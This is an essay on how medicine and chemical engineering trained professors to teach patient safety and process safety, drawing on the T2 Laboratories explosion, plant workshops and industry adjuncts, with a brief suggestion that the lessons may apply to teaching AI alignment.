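# Training professors to teach safety: what medicine and chemical engineering tried, and what it suggests for AI alignment

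## Patient safety, process safety and the shortage of people to teach them

Patient safety is the study and practice of preventing harm caused by health care itself, such as harm from a drug error or a failed handover between shifts. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous materials. Slips, falls and protective clothing belong to a separate field, usually called occupational safety. Since about 1990, medicine and chemical engineering have both come to accept that students should learn the relevant kind of safety before they graduate. Both then found that most of the people who would have to teach it had never learned it themselves.

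Medicine and chemical engineering have tried short courses, year-long programmes, workshops at chemical plants, and teaching by practising and retired engineers. Their experience may be relevant to the newer shortage of machine-learning professors who can teach alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. How relevant it is depends partly on what the doctors and chemical engineers lacked.

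### What the two fields teach

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that preventable harm in health care killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans each year. It attributed this harm more to badly designed routines of care than to negligent individuals. Sceptics challenged the death toll, but similar studies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere then found much higher rates of harm (Lucian Leape Institute, *Unmet Needs*, 2010). If the fault lies mostly in the routines, doctors need to know how to analyse and redesign them. Patient safety as a subject therefore covers how errors arise, how fatigue and equipment design affect what people do, how teams communicate, and how to tell a family what went wrong. Schools usually teach it together with quality improvement, the methods clinicians use to measure and change how care is delivered.

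*Safety on the syllabus* (American Medical News, 2010) outlines a lesson plan from the University of Missouri-Columbia School of Medicine. Students receive the real case of an infant who died of a medication overdose. The chain of errors began when a phone call distracted the resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) who was writing the order. In an exercise called a root cause analysis, the students look for causes beyond the resident's mistake, where an inquiry could easily stop. They set out the events in order, then identify contributing factors, both active (what somebody did at the time) and latent (conditions already in place, such as short staffing). They use a checklist that covers equipment, workload, supervision, protocols, management priorities and the patient's own condition. Each group finishes by defending its three main causes and three ways to stop the same thing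 happening again.

In process safety, engineers ask a similar question, ideally before an accident: what could make this reactor overheat, and what would stop it? An explosion at T2 Laboratories, a twelve-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, shows what can happen when nobody asks. The company made a petrol additive by reacting molten sodium with an organic liquid in a 2,450-gallon reactor. The reaction gives off heat, so the operator would start the cooling water at about 360°F (182°C). On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed. The reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32.

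The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) explains the causes of the accident. Above about 390°F, the sodium and the solvent begin a second, far more violent reaction. The co-owner who developed the process had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor but never went above 380°F, so he missed this reaction. The cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. The disk meant to burst and release excess pressure would open only at 400 pounds per square inch. The investigators concluded that a disk set to open at 75 would probably have vented the vessel before the second reaction started.

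The standard engineering method for finding such hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the process step by step and asks what would happen if the flow stopped, the temperature rose or somebody loaded the wrong quantity. One of T2's design consultants had pointed out that the company needed a HAZOP, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone carried one out.

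### Why an expert may know neither

The co-owner who died in T2's control room was a chemical engineer with a bachelor's degree and earlier experience in the industry. He was active on his university's advisory board for the chemical engineering curriculum. He seems to have been qualified by the standards of his profession, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, awareness of reactive hazards was not a basic part of the degree.

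Professors of chemical engineering took the same degree, and many went into research and then teaching without working in a plant first. A researcher can have a distinguished career in catalysis without ever having to consider what happens when a plant loses its cooling water.

Clinicians, by contrast, work every day in the system that produces the errors, but their training tends not to teach them how to analyse what they see. *Unmet Needs* described a medical curriculum packed with scientific facts and built around the individual physician's judgement, with little or no instruction in human factors or system design. Medical culture also credits doctors for good outcomes and blames them for bad ones. Clinicians trained in that culture learn to explain an error by naming whoever made it, which is roughly the habit that root cause analysis tries to break.

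Even senior doctors can lack formal training in safety. Robert Bonow, who graduated in 1973, was chief of cardiology at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago and ran a university centre on the quality of cardiovascular care when he decided to take a master's degree in quality and safety. He told American Medical News that until then he had learned the subject "by osmosis for a decade and a half".

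### Training the teachers

The usual remedy is faculty development, organised training that helps faculty teach something new or teach better. Faculty here means everyone who teaches in a university or teaching hospital, including practising doctors who supervise trainees on the wards. Many of these schemes are train-the-trainer (or "cascade") programmes, whose organisers expect graduates to teach others. *An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention* traces the first reported use of this approach to the Second World War, when it was used to spread job instruction through industry.

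Training professors is attractive mostly because each one can teach many students. If a programme trains *N* professors, a share *f* of them (the follow-through rate) later teach the material, and each of those reaches *s* students a year, the programme reaches *N* × *f* × *s* students a year. For example, if it trains 50 professors and each one who teaches the material reaches 40 students a year, it reaches 1,600 students a year when four in five teach it and 400 when one in five does. Organisers can more or less choose *N* by raising money and running more sessions, but *f* depends on what happens after the training ends.

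Cascades are widely used in health care, but evidence on whether they work is limited. *The impact of train-the-trainer programs on the continued professional development of nurses* (Nexø, Kingod and colleagues, 2024) started from the premise that their effectiveness was still unclear. *Protocol for a statewide randomized controlled trial to compare three training models* summarises earlier research, which had mixed results. Three small early studies in mental health pointed to a "watering down" as supervisors passed training on to staff, but the one published randomised trial found little difference between clinicians who had learned from a cascade and those who had learned from an expert. The same summary warns that a cascade can depend on one person who then changes jobs. A literature summary in *Assessing fidelity of design and training of Making Every Contact Count* suggests that health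 workers who attend training do gain knowledge but are less successful at passing it on to their colleagues.

To sort evidence of this kind, evaluators often use the four Kirkpatrick levels. Level 1 is satisfaction, level 2 is learning, level 3 is changed behaviour and level 4 is results. For a professor who attends a safety workshop, they would be something like this:

| Level | What an evaluator would want to know |
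|---|---|
| 1. Satisfaction | Did she find the workshop worthwhile? |
| 2. Learning | Does she score better on a test of the material than before? |
| 3. Behaviour | Does she teach it the following year? |
| 4. Results | Do her students later harm fewer patients, or run safer plants? |

The follow-through rate is a level 3 measure. A good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at the next. The higher levels are much harder to observe, so most evaluations measure only the lower ones. *Patient safety education in undergraduate medical education through a global lens* (Aldardeir, Abdullah and Jones, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of safety teaching for medical students and found none that reached level 4. That level is probably even harder to reach in a study of faculty training, which has to follow the professors first and then their students.

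### How large the shortage was

In medicine, *Unmet Needs* was an early and influential statement of the problem. The Lucian Leape Institute, a think tank within the US National Patient Safety Foundation, brought together about 40 educators, students, patients and safety experts in Boston in 2008 and 2009. They concluded that relatively few faculty were skilled in teaching patient safety, and that colleagues, department chairs and even deans often did not value the effort.

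The panel also thought that untrained faculty could undo what trained ones had taught, because students copy their mentors. The senior doctor on a ward may ignore or belittle a student who has learned to speak up about a hazard. The panel therefore recommended that each school find or hire some "master teachers", who might be specialists in human factors without a medical degree, and that *all* faculty learn enough safety to serve as role models. The second recommendation is very demanding, since it covers everyone who teaches. It also rests on the consensus of people already committed to the cause, who did not quantify the shortage of skilled teachers.

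*A National Assessment on Patient Safety Curricula in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Jain, Aiyer and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2012 survey of North American clerkship directors in internal medicine, the doctors who run medical students' hospital placements. Ninety-nine directors, or 82%, replied. Of those who answered the question, 45.6% said their school had a patient safety curriculum, up from 25% in a similar survey in 2006. Only 20% were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the placement. Asked about barriers, 65.3% cited a lack of trained faculty, 78.1% a lack of faculty time, and 38.0% the lack of a mandate from the dean's office.

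Not every director answered every question, so these percentages are a little less precise than they look. The 47 directors who cited a lack of trained faculty are 65.3% of those who answered that item, but just under half of all 99. The complaint is common either way, but it is not the most common one. This matters for what follows because a course can teach professors about safety without giving them any more time.

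The figures for curricula are even less firm, because they depend on what one counts. American Medical News reported that in 2007–08, two-thirds of 126 American medical schools told their accreditor that at least one required course included patient safety. Yet in the 2006 survey of clerkship directors, published as *Patient safety education at US and Canadian medical schools*, only a quarter of respondents knew of an explicit curriculum. Both can be true if many schools offered only a lecture or two. In the same survey, 72% agreed that medical school was the place to teach the subject, so a lack of goodwill was probably not the main obstacle. Later, *Patient safety topics, especially the second victim phenomenon, are neglected* found a similar problem in Europe, where 60% of the medical schools it examined covered no patient safety topics.

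A survey at the University of Colorado came closer to counting teachers. In *Expanding Training in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety*, Neumeier, Levy and colleagues (2020) surveyed the directors of the university's fellowships, the programmes in which doctors train in a subspecialty after residency. Three-quarters of the directors were interested in a formal curriculum in quality and safety, but only 25% of programmes could identify faculty able to contribute to one. The survey covered a single university, and the paper does not give the number of directors behind the percentages, so the 25% figure illustrates the shortage but is not a reliable measure of it.

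The University of Colorado then pooled its few experts and ran central seminars for fellows from every specialty. Faculty asked to sit in because they wanted to learn the material themselves, so the university created a separate series for them. Most of the fellows reported earlier training in the subject, yet they did poorly on test questions given before the seminars began. If that is typical, counting the schools that have a curriculum overstates how much people have learned from it.

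Surveys of chemical engineering departments have counted safety courses more often than they have counted people able to teach them, and even the course figures need careful reading. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote that 11% of 180 American departments required process safety in 2006. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) gives 21% of 102 for what appears to be the same survey. Both figures come to about twenty departments, so the first is presumably a share of all the departments approached and the second a share of those that replied. By 2012, 27% of 106 responding departments required process safety.

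The main figure on teachers' competence comes from a 2021 survey of readers of *Chemical Engineering Progress*, a magazine published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE's *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education* reports the results. SAChE is a programme of safety teaching materials run by the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). Forty percent of readers had received no process safety education as undergraduates, and another 37% had received less than a semester. Only 32% thought their instructors were competent to train students in it.

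That last number is weak evidence about professors teaching today. Ford and colleagues point out that the readers had graduated over many decades and that nobody broke the answers down by year. Many would have studied before SAChE existed, and most probably studied before accreditors began to require hazards in the curriculum in the early 2010s. A reader who left university in 1980 was judging professors who have long since retired. The institute also had an interest in the result, since the same article promotes its workshops for professors. The survey is still decent evidence that the profession inherited a large gap, though it gives little indication of how much remains.

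Employers' complaints support this and are more specific. Companies on the advisory board of CCPS had told the institute that new recruits lacked process safety know-how and that most academics lacked the industrial experience to teach it. Anil Gokhale, a senior director there, said more bluntly that many faculty "have never stepped into an operating facility".

A professor can therefore lack either knowledge of safety or experience of practising it. The knowledge includes what a root cause analysis is, how to size a relief system, and why people make more mistakes when they are tired. There is no obvious reason why a course could not teach this. The two professions differ less in practical experience than they seem to. Doctors work on the wards, but Neumeier and colleagues describe a severe shortage of faculty with long experience of both teaching safety and doing it. A physician may have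 treated patients for thirty years without once redesigning the routine that failed them. Chemical engineering professors often lack even the equivalent of ward experience, and one respondent to a 2023 survey of departments remarked that guest lecturers from industry connect the material to the real world better.

It is less clear that a course can fill this second gap. A few days are probably enough to learn the steps of a HAZOP, but the quality of the study depends on which failures the participants think of. At T2, the plausible failures included a drain valve that had already failed at least once and mineral scale building up in the cooling jacket. An engineer who has run a plant would likely name both within minutes, but a professor who knows reactors only from equations might name neither, and would have no way of noticing that the students' list was too short.

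## Plant workshops for chemical engineering professors

Since 1989, chemical engineers have tried to fill professors' gaps in knowledge and experience by taking them to a working plant for a few days. CCPS, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety centre, organises the workshops, and companies host them. For most of that period, professors at the workshops saw plenty of equipment and heard from plenty of engineers, but it was less clear how they should use what they learned in their own courses.

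### From a two-week course to an annual visit

In 1989 the US National Science Foundation gave Wayne State University in Detroit $54,316 for a two-week workshop on chemical process safety. The workshop brought teachers of chemical and mechanical engineering together with safety specialists from industry and universities (National Science Foundation, 1989). Topics included toxicology, fires, relief systems, risk assessment and source modelling, which means calculating how much material escapes from a leak and how fast. Participants also wrote safety problems for existing undergraduate courses.

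In the same year, according to Ford and colleagues, companies and CCPS began to offer workshops that combined talks by industry experts, tours of plants and laboratories, and sessions on how to teach the material. The chemical engineering professors Daniel Crowl, Ron Willey and Chip Howat led these workshops from the early days until 2019. In 1990 a CCPS committee published a book of safety homework problems for courses across the curriculum and distributed it for free. Crowl and Joseph Louvar also wrote a textbook, when the existing reference works were for industry and nothing suited undergraduates.

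CCPS set up SAChE in 1992 with 37 member institutions. *Continuing Our Journey to Bridge the Process Safety Gaps* (Morrison, Klein and Rockstraw) describes its job as partly to help instructors with little process safety experience prepare lessons. SAChE later developed 70 teaching modules and grew to more than 100 member institutions. The first materials were PowerPoint files and quizzes for professors to present, so a professor who knew nothing about runaway reactions still had to explain them to students. Later SAChE added certificates that students could earn by studying alone. *The safety and chemical engineering education committee* (Spicer, Willey and colleagues, 2013) lists these certificates, the teaching materials and the plant workshops as SAChE's three main activities.

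The workshops stayed small. *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education*, which Louvar wrote around 2008, describes one a year for 25 professors. The United States had about 180 chemical engineering departments at the time, so reaching one professor in each would have taken at least seven years. The aim was also modest, since Louvar wanted students to meet safety "in small quantities throughout their education" and thought employers were responsible for detailed training. On this view, professors needed some motivation and something to put in a lecture, but did not need to become specialists.

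Demand then rose because accreditation requirements changed. After the T2 explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the institute work with ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, to add reactive hazards to the curriculum. In 2011, ABET changed its criteria for chemical engineering to include the hazards of the processes students study, so accredited departments needed somebody who could teach at least a little of the subject.

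### The 2016 relaunch and who pays for it

In 2016 the institute's charitable foundation relaunched the workshops on a larger scale. It also paid to turn the SAChE modules, which only a few hundred students a year were using, into interactive online courses. CEP Magazine, the institute's own monthly, reported that nearly 100 faculty from 81 universities enrolled in the workshops in the first summer. Each went to a four-day workshop at Archer Daniels Midland in Decatur, Illinois; Cargill in Blair, Nebraska; Chevron in Richmond, California; or Dow in Freeport, Texas. The host company's engineers did much of the teaching and showed the professors around the plant, explaining the safety issues they deal with in their own work.

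One summer had thus reached about as many professors as the older programme reached in four years. AIChE's *Faculty Summer Vacations Focused on Safety* reports that 530 professors had attended between 2015 and late 2019, including more than 130 in the summer of 2019. The total passed 700 by January 2022 and 800 by 2023. These totals probably leave out the workshops before 2015, since 25 professors a year from 1989 would have added several hundred.

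Industry pays for nearly all of this. Registration, lodging and meals are free, and professors pay only for travel, according to AIChE's *Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative*. Chevron provided the initial funding for the new SAChE modules. According to Chemical Processing's *Global Faculty Workshop Teaches Professors About Process Safety* (2018), LyondellBasell, a plastics and chemicals company, gave $750,000 in 2017 and hosted a workshop in Houston the following January.

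The hosts mainly want better-prepared recruits. The institute's stated goal is for every new chemical engineering graduate to have some training in process safety, and the companies that fund it hire those graduates. A workshop presumably also lets a host impress professors who advise students about jobs, which gives it some reason to show its plant at its best. One participant at a 2019 workshop run by the chemical company BASF praised how "open & honest" the hosts were about preventing accidents, but a respondent to the 2023 survey of departments complained that industry was reluctant to share meaningful examples.

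### What professors could not use

*Closing the Gap Between Industry Needs and Academic Training* (Flodman, 2023) gives the most useful account of what went wrong, though it is favourable overall. Hunter Flodman, who teaches at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, attended a three-day workshop at Chevron as a young faculty member in 2014 and two more workshops in 2016, then began helping to run them in 2019. The first workshop gave Flodman ideas for laboratory and process control courses. The head of department also attended the Cargill workshop in 2016, which prompted the department to create a process safety course that all its chemical engineering students take.

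Flodman criticizes the host's control over most of the technical content. Companies covered different topics, in different depth and style, so what a professor learned depended on which plant had an open place. Some speakers only passed on information, and professors could not always see how to use it in a course. Each workshop had at least one academic facilitator to help with this, but the facilitator had to work with what the host chose to present.

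BASF's 2018 workshop brought 26 faculty to Wyandotte, Michigan, for three days. Coatings World lists among its topics safety culture, behaviour-based safety, hazard identification and "technical discipline". These topics make sense for a company's own staff, but it is harder to see where a thermodynamics professor would fit technical discipline into a lecture on boiling points. Participants were enthusiastic, and one of them, an assistant professor at Wayne State, expected to teach process safety differently as a result. This is evidence only at Kirkpatrick level 1, which covers participants' reactions to training.

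Not every host had this problem. One professor who attended Bayer's 2019 workshop in Iowa planned to use several exercises directly in class, including a brainstorming session on how to modify existing problems. Whether a workshop had good sessions like this seems to have depended on the host.

### Six questions and small changes

Crowl, Willey and Howat retired from the workshops in 2019, and Flodman and Tracy Carter of Northeastern University took over. A year later the pandemic closed the plants to visitors. The new facilitators had to move the workshops online, and they used the opportunity to redesign them. They cut the length from three days to two and shifted the emphasis from passing on information to helping professors use it in courses. They also organised the sessions, including the host's, around six questions that Flodman credits to Crowl and Louvar's textbook. In substance they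 are:

1. Which hazards are present?
2. What can go wrong and how?
3. How bad can it be?
4. What are the chances of it happening?
5. How great is the overall risk?
6. What keeps that risk under control?

Each host gave a virtual tour of one process, imagined an accident in it and answered the six questions for that accident. The host still chose the process, but professors could now organize what they heard under the same six questions. Between presentations, the professors talked in small online groups.

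A professor can also add a single question to an existing course by altering a problem or example already in use. Flodman calls this the "small changes method". For instance, students in a course on material and energy balances can address the first question by identifying the hazards of the chemicals in a problem they are already solving. The method suits professors who know little about safety, because they can start with one problem and add others as they become more comfortable. They also need no permission from the department and no change to the four-year plan of courses, which is a big advantage where the timetable is full. One respondent to the 2023 survey was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits from the curriculum.

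Flodman thinks that almost any course can cover the first two questions, and that courses on fluids, thermodynamics or reactors can cover the third. For the fourth and fifth, on likelihood and risk, Flodman suggests only design courses, laboratory courses and courses on process safety itself. A department that relied on small changes scattered across its courses could therefore produce students who can calculate how bad an accident would be but have never estimated how likely it is. Flodman would prefer every degree to include a full safety course.

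The idea of small changes predates 2020. Participants in the 1989 workshop wrote problems for existing courses, the 1990 problem book had the same purpose, and Louvar's "small quantities" are much the same idea. The redesign added time in the programme to work on it. After the pandemic, in-person workshops kept the new structure. The agenda for the first full day of BASF's 2023 workshop (CCPS, 2023) has a tour of just over two hours, half an hour to discuss it, 45 minutes on "What are the hazards?" and then half an hour on "Process Safety Content Integration". The next year's agenda (CCPS, 2024) also introduces the six questions before the professors see any equipment.

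The online format also reached people who could not easily travel to an American plant, and their interest encouraged CCPS to hold workshops abroad. Dow hosted the first European workshop, in Tarragona, Spain, for 27 people from 18 universities in eight countries, according to AIChE's *Dow welcomes chemical engineering educators from around the globe*.

The facilitators have since revised the questions. *A process safety framework for teaching and learning* (Carter, Flodman and Crowl, 2025) moves the question of how to eliminate or control the hazards from last to second, so students now consider whether they could do without a dangerous chemical before they work out what harm it might cause. The fifth edition of Crowl and Louvar's textbook will follow the same six questions and apply each to one 100-gallon vessel. This may matter more than any single workshop, because 89% of the required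 safety courses that use a textbook use this one, so professors who never visit a plant may still get the questions from it.

### A leak in a fluid mechanics course

Flodman suggests that a fluid mechanics class could calculate how much liquid escapes from a leaking vessel or pipeline, using equations the course already covers. Here is how this might look. Students of fluid mechanics learn to calculate the flow of a liquid through a hole. Pressure pushes the liquid out at a speed of √(2*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure in the vessel above that of the air outside and *ρ* is the density of the liquid. Multiplying the speed by the density and by the area of the hole, *A*, gives a mass flow. Real jets narrow as they leave the hole and lose a little energy to friction, so engineers also multiply by a correction factor, *C*, which is about 0.61 for a sharp-edged hole:

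mass flow = *C* × *A* × √(2*ρP*)

In an ordinary problem, the hole might be part of a flow meter. The professor changes it to a hole left by a broken-off fitting on a tank of flammable solvent. The hole is 1 cm across, the solvent's density is 800 kg/m³, and the tank's pressure is 5 bar gauge, or 500,000 pascals above atmospheric.

- The area of the hole is π × (0.005 m)², or about 0.0000785 m².
- The square root of 2 × 800 × 500,000 is about 28,300.
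- The mass flow is 0.61 × 0.0000785 × 28,300, or about 1.4 kg/s.

The students have now answered the first part of the third question, "How bad can it be?" If nobody stops the leak for ten minutes and the pressure holds, about 800 kg of solvent will escape. That is roughly a cubic metre, enough to cover 100 square metres of floor to a depth of 1 cm. An engineer can use a quantity like this to estimate the size of the fire or the vapour cloud.

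The formula also shows what matters most. A hole twice as wide lets out four times as much liquid, while doubling the pressure adds only about 41%. The professor can even run the calculation backwards for the sixth question, on control: given the flow that has to get out of an overfilled vessel, how large must the opening of its relief valve be? (A reactor whose contents are boiling, like T2's, needs harder mathematics.)

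All of this takes a few minutes of class time and requires no experience of running a plant. But the problem gives students a 1 cm hole and a ten-minute delay. In a real plant, somebody has to decide which holes to worry about and how long a leak could go unnoticed, and the formula doesn't help with that. A respondent to the 2023 survey similarly reported that students often could not think of a single way liquid might flow backwards through a pipe, partly because the equations they had learned do not deal with the causes. So the small changes method seems much better suited to "How bad can it be?" than to "What can go wrong and how?"

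### Did the professors change their courses?

In 2021, 145 professors who had attended a workshop between 2016 and 2020 answered an online survey. Flodman reports that 87% said the workshop had prompted them to add process safety content to a course, 91% had added content from the workshop, and 88% had recommended the workshops to a colleague. They answered at least a year after attending, so most had time to teach the material or drop it. If 91% of all attendees had added workshop content, the follow-through rate would be excellent.

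Most participants probably did not respond to the survey. Flodman gives no response rate, but the institute's totals allow a rough estimate. The institute had 530 participants by late 2019 and more than 700 by January 2022, so the number who attended between 2016 and 2020 was probably between those figures. This puts the response rate at roughly 21% to 27%, or a little higher if the totals count repeat attendees, such as Flodman, more than once.

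Because so many participants did not reply, the true follow-through rate is very uncertain. About 132 of the 145 who replied had added workshop content. If nobody else did, the rate for all participants would be between 19% and 25%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to have added content, the rate would be in the high fifties. The second assumption is a guess, but some gap seems likely, since professors who had not used the material had little reason to answer an email about the workshop.

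The professors who attended were also unusual to begin with. They had volunteered, often in their summer break, and paid their own fares. Ford and colleagues report a comment that faculty without industrial experience who do not teach a safety course are often not motivated to learn about safety. A department that wanted safety in every course would most need to reach these professors, and the survey provides very little evidence about how they would respond to a workshop.

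The survey relied on professors' own reports of whether they had added workshop content, and a yes could mean anything from one slide to a new course. The two main percentages also differ slightly, so at least a few professors had added workshop content but did not credit the workshop with prompting them to add safety. They may have already taught safety and only replaced one example with a better one.

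There was also no comparison group, and departments were adding safety in these years anyway. In a 2019 survey of first-year teaching that Ford and colleagues summarise, 36% of introductory chemical engineering courses had increased their process safety content over the previous five years. That figure is not directly comparable with the 91%, because it is a share of courses rather than of professors, who may teach several. Still, some of those professors would surely have added safety content without visiting a plant.

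Most of these professors also attended before the redesign. The survey covers four years of the old format and only the first year of the new one, so its figures cannot show that the six questions improved anything. If 91% really had used what they learned, the old workshops worked fairly well, and Flodman's complaint that professors could not place the material looks overstated. If the complaint is right, then having added some content must be a very weak measure of success.

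Surveys of departments give mixed evidence about what happened in the classroom. More departments spread process safety across several courses in 2023 than in 2014, as one would expect if small changes were catching on. But Ford and colleagues found that the share of courses covering process safety was fairly stable in the individual courses they could compare with earlier surveys. In material and energy balances, the course in Flodman's first example, 64% covered safety, health or the environment in 2011, against 48% of first courses and 46% of second courses in 2021. Different departments replied each time, so the decline may not be real, but these figures are not obvious evidence of a rise either.

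These changes may not last, because a professor can remove a leak problem without asking anyone, and whoever takes over the course may never learn that it was there. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, by Ford, Aurand and colleagues, includes advice from teachers who recommended the CCPS workshops but also wanted departments to remind instructors new to a course about its "unstated, secret learning objectives".

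In *Never Give Safety a Day Off*, Carter, one of the two people who run the workshops, and Davis go further and call for required safety outcomes in every chemical engineering syllabus, so that departments can hold faculty to them. At Northeastern, two colleagues with process safety experience helped the others build the material into their courses. The University of Minnesota Duluth tried confining safety to one or two courses or to modules, and found that this did not sustain a safety culture. Carter and Davis report that the broader approach has lasted five years at Northeastern and ten at Duluth. Both were describing their own departments, so some caution is in order, but years of required outcomes are stronger evidence than a yes on a questionnaire. Requiring outcomes also takes departmental agreement, which small changes were meant to avoid.

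### Fewer workshops in 2024 and 2025

Six companies hosted workshops in 2019. By 2024 there were only two workshops, at BASF in Wyandotte and at Dow in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, according to CCPS (2025). CCPS (2026) lists only one faculty workshop for 2025, a pilot with LyondellBasell and San Jacinto College, a two-year college in Texas, for people who teach future plant technicians. So CCPS seems to have held no workshop that year for professors who teach four-year chemical engineering degrees.

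The reason is unclear. Companies may have lost interest after the fundraising campaign, or most of the professors who wanted to attend may already have done so. A programme that relies on companies to host and fund it can shrink quickly even if universities still need it.

The online modules have held up better. Students and others had earned more than 360,000 SAChE certificates by the end of 2024, and CCPS describes use in 2025 as steady. But the modules are a poor substitute for a professor who can teach the subject. When Duluth compared its teaching methods, class discussion and problems solved in class worked best, and modules taken alone worked worst. Ford and colleagues pass on a warning that students who can leave all their modules to the end of term are likely to hand in falsified certificates.

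AIChE still sees a gap between classroom and plant. In its *Bridging the Gap Between Process Safety Education and Practice*, an interview about a panel planned for its November 2026 meeting, panel chair Sean Dee calls competence in process safety a key challenge for both industry and universities. Crowl, who began leading plant workshops in 1989, thinks the complaints about finding people to teach a safety course have not changed since 1990. Some recent complaints are about professors who lack industrial experience, and a few days at a plant might make up for that lack slightly. Others are about professors who do not want to teach the subject at all, and those professors are unlikely to sign up for a workshop.

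## Practising and retired engineers as instructors

A department can bring in an engineer who has spent decades working in plants, instead of sending a professor to one for a few days. The engineer already knows many of the ways a process can fail, but may never have taught and may not stay long.

### From a single lecture to a full-time post

A guest lecture requires the least from a department, because a professor runs the course as usual and gives a visitor an hour or two. According to *Lending Industrial Experience Through Reactive Hazard Examples*, an engineer from industry tells final-year design students at the South Dakota School of Mines and Technology about reactive hazards from first-hand experience. The students also do exercises and homework based on industrial systems, and finish with the SAChE module on the T2 explosion. The exercises will probably outlast the lectures, since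 the department can reuse them in years when no engineer is free.

Professors at Kansas State University attended Cargill's CCPS workshop in 2016, and the company later gave each student team in a capstone design course (a final-year project to design a whole process) its own process safety coach. *Industrial-Academic Collaboration to Teach Chemical Process Safety* (Hohn, Schlup and Anthony, 2019) describes how the coaches led sessions on finding hazards, designing them out, and the codes and standards that engineers follow. Students can ask a coach about their own design, which they can't easily do in a lecture. The company bears most of the cost, so the arrangement depends on finding a company willing to do so.

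An adjunct, a part-time teacher hired for a particular course, can teach the whole subject so that the department's own professors don't have to. Jerry Forest was an adjunct professor at Louisiana State University while working as global process safety manager for the chemical company Celanese (LSU, *Jerry Forest's Article "Knowing Your Limits" Published in Process Safety Progress*, 2018). Torres (2025) reports that at Carnegie Mellon, adjuncts with long industrial careers help to teach the design courses and cover practical topics such as process safety. Akili (2018), in *How May Adjuncts with Practical Experience Enrich Engineering Education*, thought that engineering schools were relying more on such people, partly because accreditors had put more weight on design.

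Adjuncts with a day job need some help from the university. Baukal, Price and colleagues (2011), in *Industry Adjuncts*, suggest a university close to the company and small classes, which reduce the time spent grading and meeting students. They also suggest giving adjuncts access to the copier and whiteboard markers outside office hours. Only the small classes cost much, and a large department may be unable to offer them.

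A professor of practice is hired for professional experience rather than a research record. The terms vary between universities. Michael Panethiere, an electrical engineer who holds such a post at the University of Kansas, told Andracsek in *Beyond Theory* that these jobs are full-time and permanent but outside the tenure track. The University of Arkansas advertised a chemical engineering post with the same title at half time for nine months a year. In either case, the department must fund the salary and may have to do without a researcher who would have brought in grants.

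Co-teaching a course takes the time of both an academic and an engineer, which is a lot to ask of a department that already complains about a lack of staff. But the academic can learn from the engineer, much as some hospital doctors learn safety alongside their trainees.

### Who the engineers are

Ray Mentzer is a retired engineer who became a teacher. He worked for ExxonMobil for 28 years, in more than a dozen jobs that ranged from oil and gas operations to public affairs, and retired in 2008 as a manager of safety, health, environment and security (University of Illinois' *Ray A. Mentzer*). He then taught at Texas A&M for about eight years. Since 2016, according to AIChE, he has been a professor of engineering practice at Purdue, where he teaches the process safety course that all final-year chemical engineers must take. He was still at Purdue in May 2026.

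*Process Safety Instruction in Chemical Engineering at Purdue University* (2022) describes the course. Each week, students watch a reconstruction of a real accident. They learn to model leaks, fires and explosions, and spend about a month on HAZOPs and other ways of analysing hazards. Each team of three also investigates an industrial accident and writes a report of about 15 pages on its root causes. Mentzer's years in industry probably matter most in the month on hazard analysis.

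The course is a heavy load for one instructor. It had 172 undergraduate and graduate students in autumn 2020 (Mentzer (2020), in *Purdue Process Safety & Assurance Center (P2SAC) Overview*), and a class that size in teams of three would produce nearly 60 reports. Purdue can support Mentzer better than most departments could. He is also executive director of its process safety centre, which has more than 20 industrial sponsors. They typically pay $25,000 a year for three years, according to Purdue University's *Purdue's P2SAC Brings Together 34 Companies for Landmark Process Safety Conference* (2026), so the centre would receive at least half a million dollars a year if all of them paid that.

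Joseph Louvar, the co-author of the standard textbook, also retired before teaching full courses. He left BASF after 35 years as a chemical engineer (Mon Valley Independent's *Joseph ‘Joe’ Louvar* (2024)), then taught process safety, risk assessment and process design at Wayne State for ten years (InformIT's *Chad V. Mashuga*, a page of biographies of the textbook's authors). Louvar had a doctorate from Wayne State, and Mentzer has one from Purdue. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a department looking for an engineer might start with its own former students. They also suggest that the pool is small, since few engineers in industry have both a doctorate and a career in safety.

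Other engineers teach while still practising. Wayne Fort was teaching the final-year process safety class at the University of South Carolina around 2021 while running hazard analysis workshops with Midland Engineering (AIChE's *Wayne Fort*). Fort previously worked for the chemical companies Dow, Albemarle and SI Group, and the biography mentions no retirement. Forest has since left Celanese and now consults and holds an adjunct post at Louisiana State (AIChE's *Jerry Forest*). Consultants like these may have an advantage over retired engineers because they still see how companies currently work.

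Daniel Crowl, Louvar's co-author, started as an academic. He had taught at Wayne State since 1977 when he took a summer job at BASF, where he began to learn about plants and saw how much time engineers spent on process safety. (InformIT dates the job to 1984, but the University of Utah and an abstract of Crowl's own lecture, from Inside OSU, give 1985.) He and a BASF colleague then decided to write teaching materials. In 1990 Crowl became the first Herbert H. Dow Professor for Chemical Process Safety at Michigan Technological University. He retired in August 2015 and was an adjunct at the University of Utah until 2019 (University of Illinois' *Daniel A. Crowl*). At Utah he taught a required three-credit safety course.

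Crowl's story is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train existing professors. A summer in a plant, much longer than a workshop but much shorter than a career, was enough to start him on one of the most influential careers in the subject. But his example is well known because he succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the professors who spent a summer in industry and then went back to their research.

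### Knowing a plant and knowing how to teach

Loveland and Schemel (2022) point out in *Teaching Process Safety from Different Perspectives* that outside experts often have no training in teaching, so they may struggle to adjust their methods or to judge how well students are following as the semester goes on.

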